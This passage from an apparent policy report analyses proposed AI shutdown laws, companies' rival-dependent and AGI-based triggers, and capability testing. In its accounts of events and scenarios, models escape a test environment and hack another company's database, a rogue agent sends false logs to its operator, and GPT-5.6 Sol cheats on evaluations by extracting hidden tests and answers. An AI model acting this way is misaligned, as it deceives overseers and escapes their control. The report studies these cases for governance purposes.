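Governor Newsom released recommendations from a new expert panel on 18 November, five months after the Fable order. Under them, according to CalMatters, state officials could order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous system when its developer refuses to contain it. Making the developer's refusal part of the trigger is a useful safeguard because a company can avoid the order by containing the system itself. But the state and the developer may disagree about whether the developer refused, as accounts of the June order do, so a California law should at least require the state to put its request for containment in writing.

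The day after Newsom's announcement, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with civil penalties and due process. The outline's wording is the loosest of the American proposals so far, but the sponsors are still seeking advice on the bill's text.

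In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in May. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that it would let the Secretary of State turn off data centres or AI systems that pose a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government had not endorsed it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

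The table compares the designs. The entries for the SAFE AI Act and California are based on their public announcements, and the British entry on Sobel's amendment.

| Design | Condition | Certifier | Speed | Review | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred outside structured testing | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Immediate | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, then the D.C. Circuit; a petition does not pause the order | None |
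| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Commerce Secretary | Provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after notice | Quick hearing, with the burden on the Secretary, then federal courts | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; renewal needs a fresh finding |
| AEGIS Act (draft) | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Evaluator reports within 72 hours of completing an assessment, then Commerce goes to court | The judge decides before any suspension | None reported |
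| California recommendations | Emergency in which a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system | State officials | Immediate | Any review would follow the order | None announced |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | "Serious and immediate danger" | None announced | None announced | "Due process", without details | None announced |
| UK amendments | "Catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security | Secretary of State | As much notice as possible | High Court challenge | Until operators have added safeguards and monitoring |

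The bills that allow the fastest response generally provide the weakest review. Weak review may be unavoidable on the first day of an emergency, when there is no time for a hearing, but that does not justify letting an unreviewed order last indefinitely. Of the six bills, only the FRONTIER Act clearly combines a fast response with a fixed time limit.

All the American proposals are still some way from becoming law. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as caucus chair, wanted it passed before the new Congress convened in January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. On 19 November, Trahan's office described a new version of that bill that would let states keep stricter safety laws, which the original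 would have overridden, but the office had not released the text. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the AEGIS Act as an early, private draft.

California may act before Congress. Its legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of Congress from January, but the President is a Republican, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

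### Whether the bills would have covered Hugging Face

The Kill Switch Act may not have applied to the incident its sponsors cited. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power, because it began during structured testing. OpenAI could add that there was no loss of control in the bill's sense, because its models were pursuing the goal it had set, to succeed at hacking. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly describes a system that did what it was directed to do in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*.

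The government could reasonably reply that the exclusion stopped applying when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's live database was not part of one. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. A court could decide either way, possibly months after the Secretary had issued the order.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke models into deceiving monitors and resisting shutdown, and if every success could lead to an emergency order, companies would test less or avoid recording the results. Drafters could keep that protection by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. The exclusion would then cover a model that lied to a simulated supervisor but not one that broke out. Otherwise, a developer accused of losing control of a model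 would have a strong incentive to say it was only testing the model. On 6 August Lieu argued in CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that further unauthorised hacks made his bill urgent, but any that also began in tests would raise the same doubt about whether the exclusion applied.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay by a non-lawyer, the FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report the escape, because the bill counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" whether or not it causes harm. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because Commerce would have had to show that the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage was present or impending, and the models had been looking for test answers. Commerce could argue that a model able to break into a company unprompted might soon break into a hospital.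 The emergency power covers internal use, so an order could also apply to the unreleased model.

Commerce would have faced the same difficulty under the AEGIS Act. The Act's 72-hour deadline also starts only when an evaluator completes an assessment, so it would not speed up the response to a break-in if the next periodic review were two months away. California probably would not have used its power, because OpenAI disclosed the breach and worked with Hugging Face to investigate it. The panel would, however, require developers to report such incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

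The SAFE AI Act is the most likely to fit. Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and an official could plausibly call that a serious and immediate danger. The Act's breadth makes it useful here but would also make it easier to abuse. Sobel's amendment would have helped only if the models had been running in Britain and the minister had called the theft of test answers a catastrophic risk.

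### Whether the thresholds are too high

The essay on the FRONTIER Act argues that the government would learn a great deal but could act only on very large events. After an incident like July's, Commerce could have a detailed report of a model escaping control but no emergency power to stop the developer from running it again. This gap is odd because an escape that did little damage may be the best warning the government will get.

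Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's spokesperson defended it as a set of "sensible policies" that would let the government block dangerous deployments of the most powerful models. A stronger defence is that a high threshold protects developers from officials who want to punish them, a realistic worry for Anthropic by October.

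How much protection is worthwhile depends on what "imminent" means. Suppose a shutdown costs $500 million whether or not the danger is real, while leaving a dangerous model online leads to an attack costing $5 billion. Missing the emergency is then $4.5 billion worse than acting on it. By the break-even formula for false alarms and misses, officials should act once the chance of an attack exceeds 10%. A judge who took "imminent" to mean more likely than not would refuse every request where the chance was between 10% and 50%. The figures are invented, but the example suggests that drafters should state the probability they have in mind. Otherwise, the threshold for a shutdown will depend more on the meaning of "imminent" than on the billion-dollar figure.

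A bill could reduce this problem by setting different thresholds for different remedies. A loss of control without serious harm could justify pausing internal use of the model for two weeks, while only an imminent catastrophe could justify cutting off millions of customers. The Kill Switch Act partly does this by requiring a proportionate response, but it lets the Secretary decide which remedy fits which incident.

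### Whether the power is too broad

Thierer makes the opposite objection. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and more likely to use the power wrongly. He also expects developers to do no more than meet the official standard, which would create a false baseline of safety. He thinks a power to switch off an information system raises First Amendment concerns as well. Congress considered an emergency "kill switch" for the internet in 2010 and abandoned it, partly because of fears for free speech.

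Lieu responds that people need clear authority and a process for shutting down a system that resists human control. Moran presents the bill as a way to keep control of a technology that "is going to keep advancing, and it should". Neither directly addresses the worry about abuse, and the broad loss-of-control condition gives Thierer good grounds for it. The export-control power that Commerce used in June is even broader, so a statute with a list of incidents would be an improvement if it replaced that power. But the Kill Switch Act would add a new route and leave export controls available to an official who could not find a listed incident.

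Foreign governments have noticed this too. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American kill switch over US technology. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports emergency powers for UK ministers but argues that Britain's dependence on foreign providers already gives other countries an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial reason to say this because Civo competes with those providers, but a British minister could not have kept Fable 5 running in June.

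### Whether anyone could find and stop the system

TJ Marlin, chief executive of the security company Guardrail Technologies, supports a shutdown law in principle but argues that "Detection is the real bottleneck," because nobody can shut down what they have not seen. He adds that criminals can run open or foreign models beyond the reach of any US order. He also warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be a target for anyone who wanted to steal it or fake an order.

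The sponsors' answer is mainly the reporting duty. The government would learn of incidents it might otherwise miss, but only after the company has noticed them, and the 15 days begin when the company "becomes aware". A developer that monitors its models carefully will have more to report than one that barely looks. The bill gives the Secretary subpoena and investigation powers, which would help once a suspicion arises, but it does not set a minimum standard of monitoring. Marlin's other complaint, that nobody had defined who decides or how fast, is only partly fair. The bill names the Secretary and sets deadlines for a petition, but it does not say what happens when a false alarm shuts down a critical system.

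Even a correct and timely shutdown order could fail because nobody can carry it out. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. They imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in rented data-centre space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The original developer controls neither the adapted version nor the machines, so it cannot turn the agent off.

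The Kill Switch Act would probably miss this case. The mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the system, and the developer that does earn enough would receive an order it could not obey. Colgan and colleagues find that US authorities could not lawfully cut a data centre's electricity fast enough either, and that in two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. Sobel's amendment addresses more of this problem than the American bills do, because it would require data-centre operators to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it, but the government would still need to know which data centre to call.

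## Company commitments that depend on a rival's progress or on reaching AGI

The shutdown bills would give officials power over AI developers, but developers have also written triggers for themselves in published policies and contracts. Some of these, like the fast-track clause in the four-government project, depend on how close somebody is to a breakthrough. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to reach AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic both later reserved the right to relax their safeguards because of a rival. For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In most of these arrangements, the company that would decide whether the condition was met also had the most to gain from a particular answer.

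### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a small nonprofit laboratory. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

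A company with a six-month lead can spend that time on safety tests only if the runner-up is not about to overtake it. If the runner-up drops out and lends its staff and computers, the leader has more time and more help. The promise to do this therefore works like a self-imposed emergency stop.

OpenAI did not name anyone to certify the estimate, so by default it makes the estimate itself. To do so, it would have to know how far a competitor had got with its unreleased models. The competitor would know, but would have a strong motive to exaggerate, because a convincing claim would remove a major opponent and bring free assistance.

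Even with perfect information, the wording leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Suppose it gave a rival a 55% chance of reaching AGI within two years and gave itself 60%. The typical condition would hold, but it would be unclear whether the rival was coming close "before we do". The rival must also be value-aligned and safety-conscious, and OpenAI set no criteria for either, so a reluctant board could always find some fault. Nobody could easily show afterwards that OpenAI had misjudged. If it had put the chance at 45% and the rival succeeded 18 months later, OpenAI could defend its estimate on the grounds that events with a 45% chance happen almost half the time.

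OpenAI is much more likely to leave the promise uninvoked when the condition is met than to invoke it too early, because invoking it would mean giving up the company's main business. That would have been a modest loss in 2018. By October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for all of OpenAI. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any rival met the condition, and no rival appears to have publicly claimed the help.

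It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out OpenAI's approach in April 2026 without mentioning it. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) presented this as the end of the promise to step aside. But Altman did not say that his principles replaced the Charter, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, with the clause intact. His silence about the promise is awkward because he had promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

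Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This covers more situations than the Charter clause, since no rival needs to be ahead, but it has no trigger and doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. His principles also contain a possible reason for dropping the older promise, although he did not offer it as one. He wants to prevent AI from concentrating power in a few hands, and helping a single project reach AGI first could concentrate power in that project.

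Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's original plans to restructure as a for-profit company, counted the promise among the protections at stake. In the campaign's comparison of different structures, the promise would have lapsed by default under one and survived with the rest of the Charter under another. Even if it survived, a regulator asked to enforce it would first have to settle who makes the two-year estimate.

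### Relaxing safeguards because of a rival

A rival's progress can also be a reason to loosen restrictions. Clauses allowing this appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most such initiatives are voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). So a developer can usually write its own exceptions and amend them later.

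OpenAI's framework is the Preparedness Framework. It sorts dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, into "High" and "Critical" levels that call for stronger safeguards. In the version of April 2025, OpenAI said that it might lower the safeguards it requires if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It set itself four conditions:

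- It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards lose much of their value once an equally capable model is available without them. Attackers will use the unprotected model, while legitimate users still face OpenAI's refusals. Anthropic reasoned similarly about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, pointing out that other models could find the same vulnerabilities.

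This reasoning can go wrong if every developer applies it separately. Suppose five companies each relax a safeguard because a rival has, and each correctly finds that its own change adds only a little risk. The total added risk could still be large, because attackers would have six models to try, with different weaknesses, instead of one. The duty to stay more protective than the rival is also a weak requirement. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 40%, OpenAI could go down to 50% and still satisfy the condition. The least careful developer would then largely determine how careful the others have to be.

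Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders can dispute a change only if they know about it. They would still have trouble checking the reason for it. OpenAI's staff would decide whether the rival's model was dangerous enough and its protections weak enough, and the rival would have no reason to open its systems to OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore raise a false alarm even if everyone there were honest.

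Over three versions, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made it easier for the company to loosen its own safety rules. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It expected to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. By October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

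Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On that account, Anthropic would not pause if a competitor were close behind, even if that competitor were not reckless.

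A pause by one company has little benefit if others carry on. The company that pauses loses revenue, researchers and influence, and less careful developers may take over the frontier. Anthropic took a similar position in its filing for a share sale in October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown of the frontier by Anthropic alone. On his reading, Anthropic would host outside evaluators by itself, but any other measures would have to apply across the industry. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use its models to help build better ones.

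A condition based on a lead restrains very few companies. At most one developer can be well ahead of all the others, so at most one would have to pause under such a rule, even if every developer adopted it. If the top two are only a month apart, which is when a race is most dangerous, neither has a significant lead and neither pauses. A leader that did pause could stop for only about as long as its lead lasted. A company with a four-month lead might spend three months on safeguards and then resume because it no longer had a significant lead.

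### Why a company is a poor judge of its rival

A developer that decides whether a rival is close enough to justify an exception also benefits from that exception. The partner in the joint-project scenario had the same conflict of interest, but it at least had to persuade three governments, while a developer applying its own policy can largely decide alone.

A developer knows its own unreleased models but usually sees a rival's only at release, so it may be wrong about whether it has a lead. If a pause requires a significant lead, executives who are sincerely unsure how far ahead they are can keep training without saying anything false.

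As an invented example, suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion, and continuing without adequate safeguards might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. By the break-even formula for false alarms and misses, the company should pause once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. But if the company would bear only $20 billion of the damage and other people the rest, a miss would cost it only $10 billion more than a pause, and it would wait until the chance reached 50%. A company could therefore calculate honestly and still take a risk that everyone else would reject.

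Independent directors could correct some of this. However, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, and that founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to represent the public interest. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic could help more, but they would need similar access at its rivals to measure a lead.

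Companies' statements to investors may offer another check. A company has reason to tell people buying its shares that it is well ahead, but it has to argue the opposite to explain why it won't pause. Outsiders could compare the two accounts, much as Judge Lin compared the Pentagon's memo with its officials' emails. Anthropic's filing is consistent with its policy in this respect, since it stresses how easily the company could fall behind. But companies normally include such warnings in the risk section of a prospectus, so the filing is weak evidence about the actual lead.

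### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is a better test of these problems, because the same trigger bound two parties with opposing interests. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows its wording from July 2019, when OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing in it and would become its preferred commercial partner. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft's rights stopping at AGI.

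The limit was meant to keep an early investor from owning AGI, which OpenAI had promised would benefit all of humanity. Until October 2025, however, OpenAI's board alone could decide when the company had reached AGI. Declaring AGI could end or change Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI could gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by the time the companies changed the arrangement.

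OpenAI never used this power, but according to Fortune, observers saw it as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI paying its investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to working for humanity. The investors would have no legal recourse because they had agreed to the arrangement.

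#### The reported profit test

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI in terms of profit. According to a summary of the report quoted by Willison, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors. Neither company had published the agreement.

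This test protected Microsoft better than any definition of intelligence could have. OpenAI could no longer plausibly declare AGI on the basis of a model's exam results, because it was nowhere near profits of that size. A declaration would become plausible only once Microsoft could expect its full return. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* calls the condition a payout threshold rather than a capability one, which seems right. A company could meet it with a very profitable search engine, or miss it with a system that could do any job but was sold cheaply.

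The reported profit test was also less objective than it sounds, because it used the word "able". Accountants can check last year's profit, but the ability to earn $100 billion depends on forecasts of prices, costs and competition. If OpenAI had wanted to declare early, it could have presented an optimistic forecast, and Microsoft could have countered with a pessimistic one. Under the reported terms, the companies would likely have argued about what the technology could earn instead of what it could do.

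#### The expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed its restructuring. Under the agreement, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud service would also last until AGI.

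The panel protected Microsoft against a false declaration of AGI, but it offered much less protection if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it. The procedure began with a declaration by OpenAI, so without one the panel would have had nothing to verify, at least on the published terms. Microsoft would have had little reason to complain, since its revenue share would have continued.

OpenAI still had a lot to gain from a declaration. Microsoft's revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, each year that passed before the panel verified AGI would cost it $10 billion. That much money would put heavy pressure on the panel's few experts, and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement who would choose or pay them, how long they would have, or how anyone could appeal. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft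 stated jointly that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining it had not changed, but they kept the definition secret.

The companies also reduced the pressure by making less depend on the verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI first, and its stake meant it would share in OpenAI's success either way. Its access to research methods would end in 2030 at the latest, which limited what either side could gain by hastening or delaying the verdict. A finding in 2029 would have ended that access one year early.

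The same agreement gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as much larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. The companies used a measurable limit for this continuing restriction and left expert judgment for the declaration, which might happen only once.

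#### Replacing the trigger with dates

The panel arrangement lasted six months, and neither company announced that the panel had considered a declaration. On 27 April 2026, the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

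The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read it the same way. OpenAI did not say what had happened to the rule on research methods, the other right that the panel's verdict would have ended. But its president, Greg Brockman, said in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

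OpenAI's stated reasons were simplicity, flexibility and certainty. These are credible, because both companies were planning data centres years ahead and the old terms made a large payment depend on the disputed meaning of "AGI". Under the new terms, each side could also value what it got without guessing when AGI would arrive. Microsoft could count on payments until 2030, and OpenAI knew that the payments would then end and could never exceed the cap.

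The table shows how the incentives changed.

| Terms | Who decided | Effect of finding AGI | Gain from an early finding | Gain from a late finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights stop at AGI | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Reported 2023 profit test | OpenAI, once its systems could earn about $100 billion | As before | OpenAI, but an early finding was hard to justify | Microsoft, though less once it could expect its full return |
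| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, expert panel verifies | Ends revenue share, Azure exclusivity and rights to research methods | OpenAI, if the panel agreed | Microsoft, with its model rights safe until 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None on payments | Neither | Neither |

Fixed dates were possible here because the parties were mainly dividing money, so they could estimate what a few more years of payments were worth and bargain over the price. A fast-track clause in a joint AGI project is harder to replace with a date, since the members want it to operate only if a rival is close. But drafters could still limit what depends on an emergency finding, as the October agreement limited what depended on the panel. If the finding suspended vetoes on training for two months and left vetoes on release in place, a partner would gain less by falsely claiming an emergency.

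### Claiming AGI when nothing depends on it

On 3 September 2026, 129 days after OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI trigger from their contract, OpenAI's president, Brockman, made the claim that Microsoft had feared. He ended a briefing at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The technology writer M.G. Siegler joked that everyone could now agree that nobody would ever agree on a definition, even though two companies had made AGI a key term of their contract.

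OpenAI's leaders also did not seem to agree on how much the term "AGI" meant. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Altman had reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" only days earlier. The evidence for Brockman's view was mostly very high test scores, including 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. The group behind the test said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In an article by ACS, the Australian Computer Society, the researcher Toby Walsh said that the puzzles measure one part of intelligence and that no single test will probably ever measure all of it.

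The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that OpenAI launched Astra without publishing a score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. The Charter defines AGI by such work. The newsletter concedes that a high score would not have proved the claim, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs that last for months. But GDPval was the published measure closest to the Charter's definition, and a panel verifying a declaration under that definition would surely have asked for a score.

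Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman's remark could have started a dispute over billions of dollars. Microsoft would have wanted to know whether he spoke for the company, and he would probably have said less. In September 2026 he could say it without contractual consequences, so the remark is poor evidence of what OpenAI would have certified with money at stake. The remark also doesn't show that OpenAI removed the clause to make the claim. The April terms were a compromise with Microsoft, and they kept OpenAI paying until 2030 regardless of what it built.

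The claim to have reached AGI matters for OpenAI's Charter, which still uses the term. OpenAI promised to help a rival that came close to AGI "before we do". If its leaders believe they have already reached AGI, no rival can meet that condition, and OpenAI can treat its promise as expired without estimating any rival's chances.

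## Independent capability tests as a trigger

The members of a joint project could make their emergency clause depend on outside tests of a model's capability, so that they don't have to rely on claims by a company or a partner. Several groups already run such tests. METR, a nonprofit research group, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and government institutes in the United States and Britain tested Chinese models that summer. Test scores depend on several choices the testers make, so they are a less objective trigger than they may appear. In Sol's case, one of those choices changed the result more than twentyfold.

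### How testers arrive at a number

Testers need tasks that stand in for the danger they care about. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The easiest tasks are suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually take an expert with at least ten years' experience. Ideally the tasks are also new to the model, because its score partly reflects memory if the solutions were in its training data. CAISI, the US testing body, keeps some of its tests private for this reason.

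Testers then connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and a way to keep notes. They also try to elicit its full ability, because a model that refuses a task or runs out of time reveals little about what a determined attacker could get from it. AISI gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The Chinese developer Z.ai's model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better techniques after release.

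Finally, testers decide what counts as success and estimate how far off the result could be. Using fewer tasks widens the confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data. A clause that names only a score leaves all of these choices to whoever runs the test.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) set out to measure Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. For example, if a hypothetical model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 30% of ten-hour tasks, and its odds of success fall by the same factor every time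 the length doubles, its 50% horizon is about four hours.

Sol's results were hard to score because it often cheated, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

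| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

There is a reasonable argument for each treatment. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it could do the work, which favours counting cheating as failure. But if the fear is that a system will escape control, finding a hole in a test environment is the kind of skill that matters, so counting it as success also makes some sense. Leaving the attempts out avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

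METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it had to judge whether Sol was dangerous from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, which fits that conclusion. METR was probably right, but a clause based on its measurement would in practice have depended on its opinion. METR also warned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

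### A clause that takes effect at 24 hours

Suppose the four governments in the joint project had agreed to hold back any model for review once its 50% time horizon reached 24 hours. Sol would fall below that threshold if cheating counted as failure, but would meet it under either of the other treatments. A government that wanted to release Sol could cite the report and argue that stolen answers don't show ability, while one that feared Sol could cite the same report and argue that the clause was meant for models able to steal answers from their examiners.

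Writing the scoring rule into the clause would settle that argument but would not remove the uncertainty. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gives Sol an interval of 5 to 40 hours, and leaving cheating out gives 13 to 11,400 hours. Both intervals include 24 hours, so drafters also have to say which part of the interval must reach that threshold. The clause would cover Sol under both treatments of cheating if the upper end is enough, and under neither if the lower end must reach it.

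A mistaken stop is easier to undo than a mistaken acceleration, so it is safer to use the upper end of the interval to trigger a power that stops a model, and the lower end to trigger a fast-track clause that suspends vetoes when a rival's model reaches 24 hours. Either choice gives somebody a reason to want an imprecise test. For example, a government that wanted the stop could get it by having testers use very few long tasks, which widens the interval and raises its upper end. The clause should therefore set a minimum number of tasks near the threshold and require a new test if the interval is too wide.

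The threshold also has to lie within the range that the test can measure reliably. METR described 270 hours as well beyond that range for its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If a project sets its threshold near the top of the range that today's tests can measure, testers may soon be able to tell that a model has passed it but not by how much.

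### Two scores for Astra on one day

The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, gave it two scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only notes it chooses to write. The 99.9% that supported Brockman's AGI claim came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models that preserve their hidden reasoning between steps and condense long sessions.

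With the adapter, the amount of reasoning ARC Prize allowed hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, while its scores on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort. OpenAI had found a similar effect with its previous model, Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's scores tripled when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense long sessions.

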